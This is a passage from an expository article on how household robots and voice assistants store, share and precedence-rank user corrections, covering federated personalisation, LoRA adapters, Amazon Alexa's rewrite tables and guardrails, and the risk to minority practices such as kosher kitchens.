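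In each round, every vehicle trains a copy of the shared model and sends its parameters to the server. The server combines them into a new shared model and calculates how much each parameter varies across the vehicles. Each vehicle also trains a personal copy. In that copy, a parameter's learning rate, which limits how far one training step can move it, is proportional to its variation across the fleet. Parameters that hardly differ between vehicles stay close to their shared values, and those that differ a lot can adapt to the individual driver.

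In a small simulation, three robots moved a point along a line under the same laws of motion, but each had different preferences, set by a cost function that weighed effort against results. Compared with each robot learning alone, pooling all their data reduced the error in predicting the motion from 0.0110 to 0.0101, but raised the error in predicting the robots' chosen actions from 0.0125 to 0.1967, almost sixteen times as much. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same effect in language models. If one user prefers formal replies and another prefers casual ones, a scorer trained on both rates the two styles about equally.

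In the point-moving simulation, adjusting the learning rate for each parameter barely improved on ordinary personalisation, which used one learning rate for all of them. The advantage was clearer in the driving tests, which were also simulated. In the first, seven people swapped lanes with a self-driving car, and the adaptive method predicted their behaviour best. In the second, which used a different simulator and five programmed driving styles, its error was 0.0116, compared with 0.0160 for ordinary personalisation and 0.0176 for one shared model.

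Measuring how parameters vary across a fleet can reveal differences that nobody thought to label. An engineer sorting corrections by type might classify "how much room to leave before changing lanes" as safety and give every car the same value, but the measurements would show that cautious and aggressive drivers differ. An engineer who finds that a group of parameters varies may still not know whether it holds a preference about dishes or a way of gripping them, because the measurements apply to parameters rather than lessons. They also don't show whether the variation is harmless.

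This method has more trouble with rare practices. A parameter that settles at 1 in kosher homes and 0 in all others has variance *q*(1 − *q*), where *q* is the share of homes that are kosher. The variance is 0.25 when half the homes are kosher but only about 0.02 when one in fifty is. If another parameter does split the fleet in half, the kosher one gets about 8% of the maximum learning rate. Robots in the 200 kosher homes would then be slowest to learn the practice that sets those homes apart. Nakanoya and colleagues used only three to seven vehicles or driving styles in each test, so no minority was small enough to reveal this problem.

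Li and colleagues measure variation separately for each household object, a level that people can understand. Their system predicts where to search for an object by using the most common room, a guess based on the resident's personality, or a mix of the two. Participants rated how fixed each object's place was from 1 to 5. The system uses only the common room for ratings of 4.3 or above, only the personal guess for ratings of 3.8 or below, and a mix for ratings in between. In simulated homes, personalising improved the accuracy of the first guess by 13.2 percentage points for the objects that moved around most and lowered it by 0.4 points for those with fixed places.

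A few corrections may not be enough to learn how one household's preferences differ from those of others. Eldagla and colleagues divided users' preferences about chatbot replies into a shared part and an individual part. On two datasets of real preferences, the individual part did not reliably improve predictions. Adapting the model to a new user from five examples made it 1.2 percentage points less accurate than using the shared part alone. The method did recover individual preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data, so it can detect such preferences in some conditions. Five examples may be too few, and a household that has corrected its robot five times on five different subjects has supplied even less evidence about each.

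### Common norms against household authority

Even a perfect estimate of *q* would not settle whether a majority's habits should become everyone's default. One argument for common norms is that they make robots more predictable. Sarathy, Scheutz and Malle, in *Learning Behavioral Norms in Uncertain and Changing Contexts*, argue that robots should follow human norms to improve coordination, predictability and safety. A carer who visits six homes a day benefits if every robot stops when she says "stop" and hands her knives handle first.

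For some norms, it matters more that everyone follows the same rule than which rule they follow. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) gives the example of driving on the left or the right. Neither side is better in itself, but following the local custom prevents conflicts. *Norms, Institutions, and Robots* (2018) adds that commonly accepted rules spare robots from negotiating every encounter. Visitors also need protection from bad household rules, since they can't change the settings and may not know what the owner has taught the robot.

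One argument for leaving norms to each household starts from the definition of a norm. *Cognitive Properties of Norm Representations* (Malle, Austerweil and colleagues, 2021) defines a norm as an instruction to act or not to act in a specific context, within a given community whose members demand this of each other and mostly comply. On that definition, what 9,800 households do with their dishes is not a norm for the other 200, and a family can be a community with its own norms.

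Experiments confirm that what people consider appropriate depends heavily on the place. Malle and colleagues showed people pictures of eight public places, such as a library and a beach, and asked what one is supposed to do there. Of the 80 most common answers, ten for each place, 87.5% appeared for one place only. For things one is *not* allowed to do, the figure was 48.8%. In an earlier experiment that Sarathy and colleagues describe, people accepted 97% of the actions that others had listed as allowed in a place, but only 66% of those listed as allowed somewhere else.

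Most rebukes to a robot are prohibitions, such as "not in there". The researchers found that prohibitions recur across places, so a rebuke in the kitchen is somewhat more likely to apply in the dining room too. However, participants agreed less about prohibitions than about things one is supposed to do. On average, 27% named each of the ten most common prohibitions, compared with 37% for things one is supposed to do. The researchers chose public places as the settings most likely to bring out shared norms, so their results probably overstate the agreement between private homes.

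The little direct evidence about homes suggests that people want different things from a robot. In a study by Patel and Chernova, five older adults each discussed 74 to 85 household tasks, saying whether they wanted the robot to do the task, wait, remind them or leave it alone. Their average pairwise agreement was 0.23 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For mixing a birthday cake, one participant trusted the robot to follow the recipe, while another was particular about cooking and wanted to do it personally, so no shared rule could respect both wishes.

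The threshold rule can also fail minority households. Suppose an owner says, "Wash all the dishes together, it saves water," and 49 homes in 50 would be happy with that. Then *q* is 0.98, well above the threshold of 0.8. In a kosher kitchen, though, washing meat and milk dishes together can make them unfit for use, which is a much greater loss than an untidy cupboard. If that loss is 100 times the others' gain, the threshold rises to 0.99, and the change should not go to everyone. A maker that uses a typical value of *C* for every home would miss this, and it might not notice complaints from 2% of households. The same families would also have to keep undoing changes that suit the majority.

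Defenders of common norms fairly point out that a robot arrives with some defaults anyway. If robots don't learn from the majority, they keep whatever defaults their designers happened to choose, and thousands of families have to teach them the same ordinary habits. It can also be unclear who has authority within a household, as when parents want the robot to enter a teenager's bedroom and the teenager doesn't.

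A maker can combine the two positions by setting a minimum safety standard for every household and letting each household decide the rest. The software in *Interpreting Context-Aware Human Preferences for Multi-Objective Robot Navigation* (2026) compares each new user preference with basic objectives, including safety, and stores the resulting rule with the circumstances in which it applies, such as the type of room and whether people are present. The case for a common minimum is strongest where a household's choice could injure a guest, a child or a neighbour, and weak for dishes, where a shared rule protects nobody. A ban on using the stove falls in between and is harder to judge, because it protects one resident but deprives another of hot meals.

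### Sharing with similar homes

A correction can also be shared with a group of similar households, rather than with just one home or all 10,000. Among kosher households, *q* for the rule about milk dishes may be close to 1, although it is only 0.02 across the fleet. Sharing the rule within that group would avoid most of the repeated teaching without disturbing other kitchens.

It is hard to decide who belongs to the group. A maker could go by age, income, district or surname, but such traits are often poor guides. Patel and Chernova's interviewees were all older adults but agreed little. In Li and colleagues' study, participants compared search suggestions based on their personality with suggestions based on what most people do. Even for objects that move around a lot, they preferred the personality-based suggestion in only 36.3% of the comparisons that weren't ties. If a maker sent the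 milk-dish rule to a whole district where one household in five keeps kosher, four out of five recipients would get a rule they didn't want.

Grouping homes by what people do avoids some of this stereotyping. *Collaborative Filtering for Predicting User Preferences for Organizing Objects* (2015), an early version for household robots, finds patterns in how different users arrange objects and uses them to predict how a particular user would tidy up. It needs no description of the users. If one family sorts its cupboards the same way as certain others, the robot would use those families' other habits to predict the rest of that family's preferences.

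Behaviour can mislead too, especially when a practice is rare. Suppose nine in ten kosher households would object when the robot mixes two particular plates, and one in a hundred other households would object for an unrelated reason. If a family objects, the chance that it keeps kosher rises from 2% to about 65%. This is still below the 0.8 threshold, so the robot shouldn't rearrange the cupboards on that evidence alone. It could ask, "Should I keep meat and milk dishes apart everywhere?", and the family could accept the whole set of rules with one word.

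Asking also lets people decide whether to join a group whose membership list would reveal their religion, even if the group were labelled only with a number. A group of homes with visiting carers would be just as revealing but less useful, because its robots would have no common rule to learn. One family leaves the back door unlocked for carers, another has a key safe and a third relies on a neighbour.

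## Keeping a correction within one household

The family with the early-morning carer may want its back door left unlocked for years. Its robot has to keep following that request through every software update, then drop it when the carer stops coming. How well the robot can do this depends on how it stores the request.

A robot can store a local adaptation in four main forms. A *written rule* is a sentence that the robot looks up when the rule applies. A *user embedding* is a list of numbers that represents one person, which a shared network takes as an extra input. *Extra weights* are a small set of numbers, trained for one household, that adjust a shared network's behavior without changing its original weights. A *separate local model* learns only from one home's data.

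| Form | When it takes effect | How to inspect it | How to erase it | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule | At once | Read it | Delete the sentence | The rule is too broad, or the policy doesn't follow it |
| User embedding | Usually after training | Watch the robot | Delete the numbers, though the shared network may keep the behaviour | Users' behaviours blur together as their number grows |
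| Extra weights | After training | Watch the robot | Delete the whole set; single lessons are hard to remove | Ordinary skills get worse, or the lesson fails in a rearranged room |
| Separate local model | After the home has supplied enough data | Watch the robot | Delete the model | The home never supplies enough data |

### Rules and reference photos

In *TidyBot*, Wu, Antonova and colleagues (2023) had a language model write such rules from a few examples. In one case, a person says that yellow shirts and white socks go in the drawer, while dark purple and black shirts go in the closet. The model summarises this as a rule that light clothes go in the drawer and dark clothes in the closet. An image classifier then only has to tell light clothes from dark ones. In 96 scenarios described in text, with two examples for each storage place, the method chose the right place for 91.2% of new objects.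 In real rooms, the robot put away 85.0% of objects correctly.

An owner can read the rule and spot a mistake in it. For example, if someone keeps all their socks in the drawer, the robot would still put the black ones in the closet, because the four examples fit both that habit and the model's summary. Editing the rule changes the robot's choices immediately. Deleting it erases the lesson only if the robot also deletes the examples, since it could use them to write the same rule again.

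But even a correct rule that reaches the robot in time has no effect unless the policy acts on it. In TidyBot, a language model applies the rule when it chooses where each object goes. Vision-language-action models have no such step. *LIBERO-PeRM* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested six of them in simulation by adding a preference to the instruction, such as picking up a mug by its handle. The researchers scored each attempt from 0 to 1 for how well it met the preference, counting only completed tasks. The best model, π0.5, completed 97.6% of tasks without a preference. With preferences about how to grasp or place something, it completed every task but averaged only 25% for satisfying the preference. Across all types of preference, it averaged 37.9%.

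Photographs can help when a robot doesn't recognise what a rule names, such as cast iron. Lee, Mo and Han (2025), in *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting*, stored about five photos of a user's object. When the user asks for "my cup", the software finds everything in view that looks like a cup and picks the one that is the closest match for the most photos. It then tints that cup red in the camera images and changes the instruction to "the red cup". The robot's network needs no retraining, and the preparation takes 0.26 seconds at the start of each task.

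On a real arm, with two lookalikes beside each target, this raised the rate of correct selections from 30% to 80%. Adding a description of the object in words gave a rate of 40% to 45%. Success at picking up the object and putting it somewhere rose from 18.8% to 58.8%. In about half of the failures, the software marked different objects in different camera views. In the rest, it marked the right object but the network failed to carry out the task.

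Five photos stored with the owner's rule could therefore protect her pan even if the robot can't tell iron from aluminium, but they wouldn't protect the next iron pan she buys. If the software finds no match, it passes on the unmarked image, so the robot may carry on as if she had never corrected it.

### Behaviour behind a password

Lee and colleagues also tried storing each object as an embedding. This method recognised the object in more than 95% of tests on still images, but helped little when the arm had to move. They found that the network's attention drifted away from the object as the arm moved.

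Embeddings can also represent people. In *Fine-Tuning Robot Policies While Maintaining User Privacy*, Christie, Parekh and Losey (2025) used them to stop one user from discovering another's habits by watching the robot. In their system, PRoP, each user has a key, such as a password. A small network converts the key into a list of numbers, which multiply the signals inside the shared policy. The robot behaves as a user taught it when it has that user's key. If the key is wrong or missing, it should behave as it did before anyone personalised it. To achieve this, the researchers trained the policy on real keys, random keys and keys that were almost right.

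In a study of PRoP, 12 people each ordered a sandwich through a website, using a username and password. A robot arm then assembled sandwiches using PRoP and two standard alternatives, given each participant's own key, a random key and a key that differed from the participant's by one bit. PRoP had the best average score for making the right sandwich for each key, but its advantage over at least one alternative was not statistically significant. It revealed orders when given a wrong key significantly less often than one of the alternatives did.

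A family that keeps kosher might not want its robot to demonstrate the family's practices to anyone who borrows it. But PRoP makes those practices hard to erase because it blends personal behaviour into weights that all its users share. If the family destroys its key, the behaviour becomes hard to reach but stays in the network. Removing it would probably require retraining the network without that family's data.

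A network can also handle only a limited number of users. In an image-recognition test with a small network, Christie, Parekh and Losey found that performance held steady up to about 16 users and then declined. That is enough for a family and its regular visitors, but far too few for 10,000 households. A larger network might handle more users.

### Extra weights for one home

The most common form of extra weights is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. *Does Every User Need a Private LoRA?* (2026), a paper about language models, describes a method that fits one such set to each user. If *W* is a table of weights in the shared network, the personalised network uses

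*W* + *sBA*

where *B* and *A* are two narrow tables of trained numbers and *s* is a scaling factor. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With *B* only eight columns wide and *A* eight rows high, the household's part contains 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A maker could store a set for every home and remove a family's adaptation by deleting one small file. But the same set affects everything the user asks for, so a lesson about pans could also change how the robot folds towels.

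Li, Tang and colleagues showed how serious that can be in simulated robots. After they trained extra weights on examples of preferences, π0.5 averaged 82.5% for satisfying them. Its success rate on ordinary tasks was only 52.3% when they trained the weights on those tasks first and preferences afterwards, but 91.0% when they mixed the two kinds of example. A home robot that trains only on each new correction as it arrives risks a similar drop, so it needs to keep practising its old tasks. With preferences about movement, however, such as avoiding a certain object, the robot completed 66.9% of tasks after mixed training, compared with 90.0% after training on preferences alone.

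The lessons also depended heavily on the room's layout. When the researchers changed the layout but kept the task and the preference the same, satisfaction fell to 28.4%. An owner who moves her furniture may have to teach her robot the same habit again.

Deleting one lesson could be harder than deleting all of them. In another test, the researchers trained a policy on one preference alone and on that preference combined with a second, then asked for the second by itself. The robot completed 37.5% of the tasks but never satisfied the second preference. The policy had evidently not learned that preference separately, which suggests that an engineer could not easily remove the first and leave the second intact.

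### A change to one robot's stored features

An owner who has just corrected a robot expects it to behave differently the next time, but X Development's correction instance helps to retrain a shared network, which can take weeks. A related patent, *Update of local features model based on correction to robot action* (Shankar, Hudson and Toshev, 2021), describes how the same correction can change one robot immediately.

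The robot in this method identifies objects in two stages. A neural network first turns the camera image into an embedding, which works like a position on a map where similar objects lie close together. The robot then chooses the nearest label, such as "bowl" or "hat", from a locally stored list that gives each label's position. A correction changes the list but not the network.

In a simplified map with only one dimension, "bowl" is at 0 and "hat" is at 10. The robot sees an object at 4, which is closer to "bowl", and announces that it is picking up a bowl. The user answers, "That's a hat." The robot then moves "hat" to 7, the average of its old position and the object's. The object is now 3 away from "hat" and 4 from "bowl", so the robot will label it correctly next time. The robot can also move "bowl" further from the object, or add a new label if the list has no suitable one.

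The same numbers show how the method can go wrong. Before the correction, the robot called anything below 5 a bowl. Now the boundary is at 3.5, so it calls a real bowl at 4.5 a hat. The owner can read the labels on the list, but the positions would mean nothing to her, and she might not notice the mistake until the robot puts a bowl on the hat stand. A new label is easy to delete, but the robot can undo an average only if it has kept the old position.

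The pan's owner could say "that's cast iron" and the robot would add the label at the pan's position. This works only if the shared network puts iron and aluminium pans in different places. Otherwise, the robot will start washing both by hand.

One version in the patent also sends the correction to remote computers, which use it to retrain the network for other robots. The owner's robot is fixed immediately, but the correction spreads beyond her home unless the maker turns off the upload.

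### Mixing local and shared models

A separate local model gives a household the most freedom. *PARAssist* (2026) describes an earlier method in which a person compared pairs of trajectories and software learned a scoring formula for that person's preferred driving style. But one home rarely produces enough data to train a large network. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of phone keyboards, where a typical user supplies hundreds of samples but the model's complexity is in the millions.

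They separate two sources of error. The error from having too little data is roughly proportional to √(*d*/*m*), where *d* measures the model's complexity and *m* is the number of examples. With 10,000 equally active homes, pooling makes this error about 100 times smaller. But a shared model also has error from the mismatch between the typical home and the one it is serving. More data from typical homes doesn't reduce that mismatch, so a kosher family would still get a robot fitted to other people's kitchens.

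Mansour and colleagues propose three compromises between local and shared models:

- **User clustering.** The server trains several models and assigns each user to the one that makes the fewest errors on that user's data. It then retrains each model on its own users and repeats the process. The number of groups is usually small, so a practice found in one home in fifty may never get its own model.
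- **Data interpolation.** The software trains one model per user on a weighted mix of local and shared data. Suppose it combines 20 recordings from one kitchen with 100 from other kitchens and gives each group half the weight. Each local recording then counts five times as much as an outside one. The drawback is privacy, because training on the robot would require sending it recordings from strangers' homes.
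- **Model interpolation.** The software keeps a local model, *h*ₗ, and a shared one, *h*𝒸, and combines their outputs as λ*h*ₗ + (1 − λ)*h*𝒸. The number λ lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much the local model counts.

Suppose the shared model gives a 30% probability that someone wants the pan washed by hand, while the owner's local model gives 90%. If λ is 0.25, the combined probability is 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 30% = 45%, and the robot still puts the pan in the dishwasher. If λ is 0.5, the result is 60%, and the robot washes it by hand. The choice changes when λ passes one third. A robot should start with a low λ, while the local model is based on only one or two corrections, and raise it as evidence accumulates.

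Averaging the two models' outputs works for choices between options but can be dangerous for movements. If the local model steers the arm to the left of a glass and the shared model steers it to the right, the average path goes through the glass. Averaging is also a poor way to store a religious rule, since the family wants its dishes kept apart every time and the averaged model might do so with only 60% probability.

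The researchers tested all three approaches on handwriting from 3,400 people. A single shared model recognised 84.3% of characters, and two clusters raised this to 89.1%. Both forms of interpolation reached about 90%, but so did training the shared model a little more on each person's writing. On this task, personalising the model at all mattered much more than the choice of method.

*Federated Learning of Socially Appropriate Agent Behaviours in Simulated Home Environments* (Checker, Churamani and Gunes, 2024) found no clear benefit from keeping part of a robot's network local, but its data were unlikely to reveal one. The study used about 1,000 simulated living-room scenes with a Pepper robot. Crowd workers had rated how appropriate it would be for the robot to do each of eight things, such as vacuuming, carrying food or starting a conversation. The researchers divided most of the scenes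 between two or ten simulated robots, which learned to predict the ratings and regularly averaged their weights. Averaging all the layers worked about as well as keeping some local. With ten robots, the typical error was 0.475 for both methods. When slightly varied copies of the scenes were added, it was 0.462 for full averaging and 0.473 for the other method. But each robot received an equal share of the same crowd's ratings, so no simulated household had unusual norms for a local layer to learn, and all the robots were tested on the same set of scenes.

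### Which instruction wins

Once a home has its own rules, they will sometimes conflict with the maker's software or with each other. A robot could settle most conflicts with a fixed order of precedence:

1. shared safety limits
2. household rules about a particular person, object or time
3. general household rules
4. shared defaults

Under this order, "the cast-iron pan stays out" overrides "pots and pans go on the bottom rack", and both stay in place after an update that changes how other robots load a dishwasher. If the update adds the rule about iron pans for all robots, the local copy becomes redundant, but the robot should keep it in case the maker later withdraws the update.

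Written rules are the easiest corrections to carry through an update because the new network can use the same sentence. A label's position on the old network's map could be meaningless on the new one, so Shankar and colleagues have the robot save the original images, pass them through the new network and apply the correction again. Extra weights trained for one version of a network may also need retraining for the next. In both cases the robot has to keep the data behind a correction, which complicates erasing it completely.

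Some adaptations can also become harmful after an update. CorrectVLA's small push compensates for a specific error in the arm's movement, so if the maker fixes that error, the push will create a new one. Before switching to the new software, the robot should replay the household's saved corrections and check that it would still act on them. If it wouldn't, it can keep the old version for a while or ask the owner.

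Disagreements between residents are harder because neither person's rule is just a default. Software has to choose between their instructions before they reach the policy, because giving the policy both doesn't resolve the conflict. When Li, Tang and colleagues gave a robot two incompatible preferences at once, it completed 66% of the tasks, its average score for satisfying either preference was under 48%, and neither preference clearly prevailed.

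Where possible, each resident's rule should apply to that person's own belongings and room. Separate keys, as in PRoP, suit tasks the robot does for one person at a time, like making a sandwich. They don't help with a shared pan, because the robot can't both put it in the dishwasher and leave it out. Obeying whoever spoke last would reward persistence and could leave the robot reversing itself every evening. For shared things, the robot should choose the action that is easier to undo, such as leaving the pan on the worktop, and ask the residents to agree. The same test favours a resident who keeps kosher over one who finds it inconvenient, because separated plates can be stored together later, but a mix-up may be permanent.

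A shared safety limit should override the owner when obeying them could seriously injure someone. Owners should be free to make a limit stricter for their own home. A limit should describe the danger and leave the solution open. For example, "Keep bleach where a child can't reach it" lets a wheelchair user store it in a locked low cupboard.

The back door is less clear-cut. Adults may decide how to secure their own home, but everyone who sleeps there shares the risk. The robot could accept the instruction only from a confirmed adult resident and look for a safer way to meet the need, such as unlocking the door at five to six instead of leaving it unlocked all night. The rule should also have an end date, so it doesn't outlast the carer's visits.

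The maker can't leave these decisions to the learned policy either. When Li, Tang and colleagues gave a simulated robot a preference that was incompatible with its task, it followed the task in 33.3% of attempts, the preference in 29.2%, and neither in the other 37.5%. A safety limit needs a separate check that can stop the arm whatever the policy outputs.

### Teaching the same lesson in every home

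The main drawback of keeping corrections local is repetition. If it takes ten corrections to teach a robot to keep meat and milk dishes apart, with separate sponges and shelves, 200 kosher families will make 2,000 corrections to teach the same rules. Each robot may also have to make a mistake before its owner thinks to mention it, so every affected home could lose a layer of baked-on oil from its iron pan. Avoiding this repetition and damage is part of the benefit of sharing a correction that passes the threshold.

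Guerdan and Gunes (2022), in *Federated Continual Learning for Socially Aware Robotics*, measured how much accuracy robots lose by learning alone. They used ratings from 12 people who had looked at pictures of a robot among people and objects and judged how much it would disturb the humans. Three simulated robots each learned from four of these people in turn. The average squared error in predicting the ratings was:

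| How the robots learned | Error |
|---|---|
| A separate model for each person | 0.0735 |
| One model per robot, carried over from person to person | 0.0482 |
| Models that also shared weight updates between robots | 0.0363 |
| One model trained on everyone's ratings together | 0.0296 |

Sharing updates roughly halved the error compared with separate models. Robots that learned without sharing did badly with people who had rated few pictures. One person had rated fewer than 70, while the most active had rated 2,500. A household that rarely corrects its robot is in a similar position, although it may make few corrections because the robot already suits it. But when the researchers kept only a fifth of the training data, all the methods they compared performed about equally well.

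People in the study rated pictures of the same kind of scene rather than correcting a robot at home, so the result is more relevant to how close a robot should come to someone on the sofa than to which cupboard holds the milk dishes. If a maker keeps every correction local, a new customer's robot won't benefit from what other people have already taught their robots about things like how close to come.

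## Sharing a correction as an explicit entry

The simplest way to spare 200 families from teaching their robots the same rule is to write it down once and have every robot look it up. Amazon and Tesla have designed systems like this that draw on the behaviour of ordinary customers. Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, used a table that replaced failed requests with better ones. Tesla planned a shared map of road objects that its cars could safely ignore.

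Both systems are informative because untrained customers corrected them, whereas most of the robot studies relied on researchers or skilled operators. Amazon's researchers also published a good deal about what went wrong. However, neither system is a household robot. Alexa doesn't handle physical objects, and a car drives on public roads, where everyone follows roughly the same rules.

### Alexa's table of rewrites

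People who get the wrong result from a voice assistant often try again in different words. *Feedback-based self-learning in large-scale conversational AI agents* (Ponnusamy, Ghias and colleagues, 2021) described how Alexa learned from these second attempts. In one example, Alexa hears "play maj and dragons" and replies that it can't find the artist. Some customers give up, but others pronounce the name more carefully, and Alexa hears "play imagine dragons". The second attempt corrects the first, although the customer only wants to hear music.

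Alexa stored what it learned as pairs of phrases, such as "play babe shark" and "play baby shark". When it heard the first phrase from any customer, it acted on the second. It usually didn't ask for confirmation, because asking each time would itself have been annoying.

To find the pairs, the researchers took three months of de-identified logs from millions of customers and divided them into sessions, in which each request came within 45 seconds of the last. They grouped requests that Alexa's software interpreted in the same way, to pool the evidence from requests with slightly different wording. They counted a session as a failure if the customer cut Alexa off, for example by saying "stop", or gave up after an error message. They counted every other session as a success, even if a dissatisfied customer had put up with the result.

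### Choosing a rewrite with a Markov chain

A failed request can lead to different second attempts, so the system needs a way to choose between them. Ponnusamy and colleagues used an *absorbing Markov chain*, a model that moves from state to state with fixed probabilities until it reaches a state it cannot leave. The ordinary states are requests, and the two final states are success and failure. The model assumes that what a customer does next depends only on the latest request.

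Suppose customers say "play Fearless" (request A) and Alexa plays the Pink Floyd song of that name. The percentages here are invented: 20% of sessions succeed at that point, 50% continue with "play Fearless by Taylor Swift" (B), 10% continue with "play the album Fearless" (C), and customers abandon the other 20%. Request B succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise leads to C, which always succeeds.

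For each request *t*, the system calculates the probability that a session starting at A ends in success at *t*:

score(*t*) = *N*(A, *t*) × *s*(*t*)

Here *s*(*t*) is the chance that a session at *t* succeeds immediately, and *N*(A, *t*) is the average number of times a session starting at A reaches *t*. If *Q* is the table of probabilities for moving from one request to another, and *I* is the identity matrix, then

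*N* = *I* + *Q* + *Q*² + *Q*³ + … = (*I* − *Q*)⁻¹

The first term counts the starting request, the second counts requests reached in one step, the third counts those reached in two, and so on. This example has only two routes to C, one direct and one through B.

| Request | Average visits, starting at A | Immediate success | Sessions that succeed here |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: "play Fearless" | 1 | 20% | 20% |
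| B: "play Fearless by Taylor Swift" | 0.5 | 90% | 45% |
| C: "play the album Fearless" | 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.15 | 100% | 15% |

Alexa rewrites A to B because B has the highest score. C is the more reliable request, but few people who begin with A end up making it. If A had scored highest, Alexa would have left it unchanged.

The winning request only has to score higher than each of the others. In the example, 20% of sessions ended happily with Pink Floyd, and those customers will now hear Taylor Swift. The researchers acknowledged that a rewrite can help most users and make things worse for the rest. Under the threshold rule for sharing, B would be a doubtful choice if a wrong song annoyed people much more than a right one pleased them.

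The method can also learn what people settle for instead of what they want. One bad rewrite changed "play swaggy playlist" to "shuffle my songs", because customers tended to end with something generic after several failed requests. Home robots could make the same mistake if owners repeatedly failed to explain where a pan belongs and finally said, "Just leave it on the worktop." The log would record this as a success, and the robots would start leaving everyone's pans on the worktop.

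### Measuring the gains and withdrawing bad rewrites

Annotators checked 5,679 pairs and judged 93.4% of the rewrites accurate. A neural network that composed its own rewrites for the same requests reached 55.2%. In a two-week trial with live customers, rewriting reduced defects (exchanges that a separate model judged unsatisfactory for the customer) by more than 30% compared with leaving requests unchanged.

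Three months after the release, Ponnusamy and colleagues counted the distinct rewrites that had made results significantly better or worse. The helpful ones outnumbered the harmful ones by 11.8 to 1, so about one in thirteen of these rewrites did harm. Each rewrite counts once, however many customers it affects, so a mistake on a very popular request counts the same as a mistake on a rare one.

Some rewrites became wrong because circumstances changed. When customers asked for Lil Wayne's "Carter Five" before Alexa could play it, many settled for "Carter Four", and the system learned to substitute it. Once the newer album became available, the rewrite gave people the wrong album.

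The system therefore had a guardrail that ran every four hours, while the search for new rewrites ran once a day. The guardrail compared how often a request failed with and without its rewrite, and withdrew the rewrite if it made failure significantly more likely. For example, removing the artist's name from "play walk hard by dewey cox" led to 8 failures in 24 attempts, compared with 6 in 8 for the original, so that rewrite stayed. For rare requests, the guardrail estimated failure rates from rewrites with similar content. It predicted that shortening "play happier by d.j. marshmello" to "play happier" would raise the failure rate from 30.9% to 60.5%, and removed that rewrite.

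The guardrail missed most of the bad rewrites. From a sample of 921, the researchers estimated that 6.4% of distinct rewrites in use were bad, and that the guardrail caught about 12.9% of those. It also removed some good rewrites. Annotators checked 152 of the removed rewrites and found that only 113 should have been removed. Both the catch rate and the share of correct removals would be higher if common requests counted for more, since the guardrail has more evidence about them.

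Keeping a rewrite until there is good evidence against it is reasonable for music, but it would be reckless for a request to leave the back door unlocked. This kind of guardrail also catches only failures that people notice. If robots left doors unlocked, complaints might fall because nobody would have to look for a key, and the change would pass the test until a burglary happened.

### When the system learned from its own rewrites

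As Alexa's rewrites spread, they changed the logs the system learned from. Ponnusamy, Mathialagan and colleagues (2022) found in *Self-Aware Feedback-Based Self-Learning in Large-Scale Conversational AI* that this caused two opposite errors, depending on how the system treated its own rewrites in the logs.

If the system ignores its own rewrites when it learns from the log, it credits their success to the original request. Suppose Alexa often hears "play theme" when people want the song "Team", and learns to substitute "play team by lorde". Customers get the right song and stop rephrasing. The log now shows "play theme" followed by success, so the system treats the phrase as needing no rewrite and drops the entry. The failures return, customers rephrase again, and the system relearns the entry. This cycle can repeat indefinitely.

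The opposite error came from always treating a rewrite as if the customer had said it. Suppose "play la da dee" works well, but a faulty rewrite changes it to "play lady". The log now shows customers moving from the first request to the second and then being dissatisfied. The system attributes these failures to the original request, although its own rewrite caused them, and it may recover slowly or never.

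The pan could cause the first kind of error in a robot fleet. Once every robot washes cast iron by hand, owners have no reason to complain about iron pans in the dishwasher. A system that retrains on recent complaints would then drop the rule, and robots would ruin another layer of baked-on oil before the complaints returned. To prevent this, each robot's record has to include the shared entries in force as well as the household's own adaptations.

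To fix this, the new model keeps the customer's words separate from the system's rewrite and weights each rewrite by the evidence that it helps. For every rewrite, it estimates α, the probability that the request succeeds more often with the rewrite than without it. If α is high, the model treats the rewrite as a step between the customer's original request and their next one; if α is low, it mostly skips the rewrite and connects the two requests directly. It estimates α from the individual customer's history if there is enough of it, then from all customers' history, and failing that from how well similar kinds of change have worked, such as adding an artist's name.

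When the researchers repeatedly retrained both models on fresh feedback, the old model became less accurate and the new one improved. In a live trial in six languages that lasted nearly six weeks, the new model reduced defects by 22.73% (German) to 31.22% (French) compared with the old one.

For this repair to work, the system must leave some requests alone so that it can compare them with the rewrites. *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems* (Liu, Guo and colleagues) describes experiments in which Alexa deliberately withheld 2% of the rewrites it would have made. That does little harm when the result is the wrong song. With the pan, robots would still put cast iron in the dishwasher 2% of the time to check that the rule is needed, so a maker might prefer to ask a few owners instead.

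Ponnusamy and colleagues warned that if a popular rewrite suddenly went bad, the model might need about as much negative feedback to correct it as the positive feedback it had already collected, and many customers could have bad experiences in the meantime. They relied on faster outside checks to limit the damage and suggested giving recent data more weight.

### One table for everyone and one for each person

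A shared table of rewrites can't serve both customers when they mean different things by the same words. Fan, Cho and colleagues (2021), in *Search based Self-Learning Query Rewrite System in Conversational AI*, added a second store of rewrites for each user. In their example, "turn on the moon light" is correct for a customer with a lamp called "the moon", but for others it may be a slip for "moonlight sonata".

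The shared store held past requests from all customers and how often each had failed. Each user's personal store held requests that had worked for them in the previous 30 days. When someone spoke, the software looked for similar requests in both stores and ranked the shared candidates with a separate model. If both stores produced a rewrite, the personal one took priority. The same order of precedence would let a household's rule override a fleet's default.

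The personal store was most useful for names that exist in only one home. Many people have a smart camera and say "turn on cam", so a shared table would leave that phrase unchanged. For a customer with a device called "kim", the personal store changed the phrase to "turn on kim". In live trials, the new shared search reduced defects by 13% beyond what the older table had achieved, and adding the personal store reduced them by another 4%. In production, the two stores supplied roughly equal numbers of rewrites.

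The personal store also suits the rule about milk dishes better. If robots learned from everyone's sessions together, they would keep storing plates in one stack, because 98% of families would accept that. A separate store for each household could hold the exception even if most families didn't share it. But Alexa's version could only suggest requests that had already worked for that customer. A kosher family with a new robot would start with an empty store and would still have to teach the robot the rule.

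### What Amazon uses now

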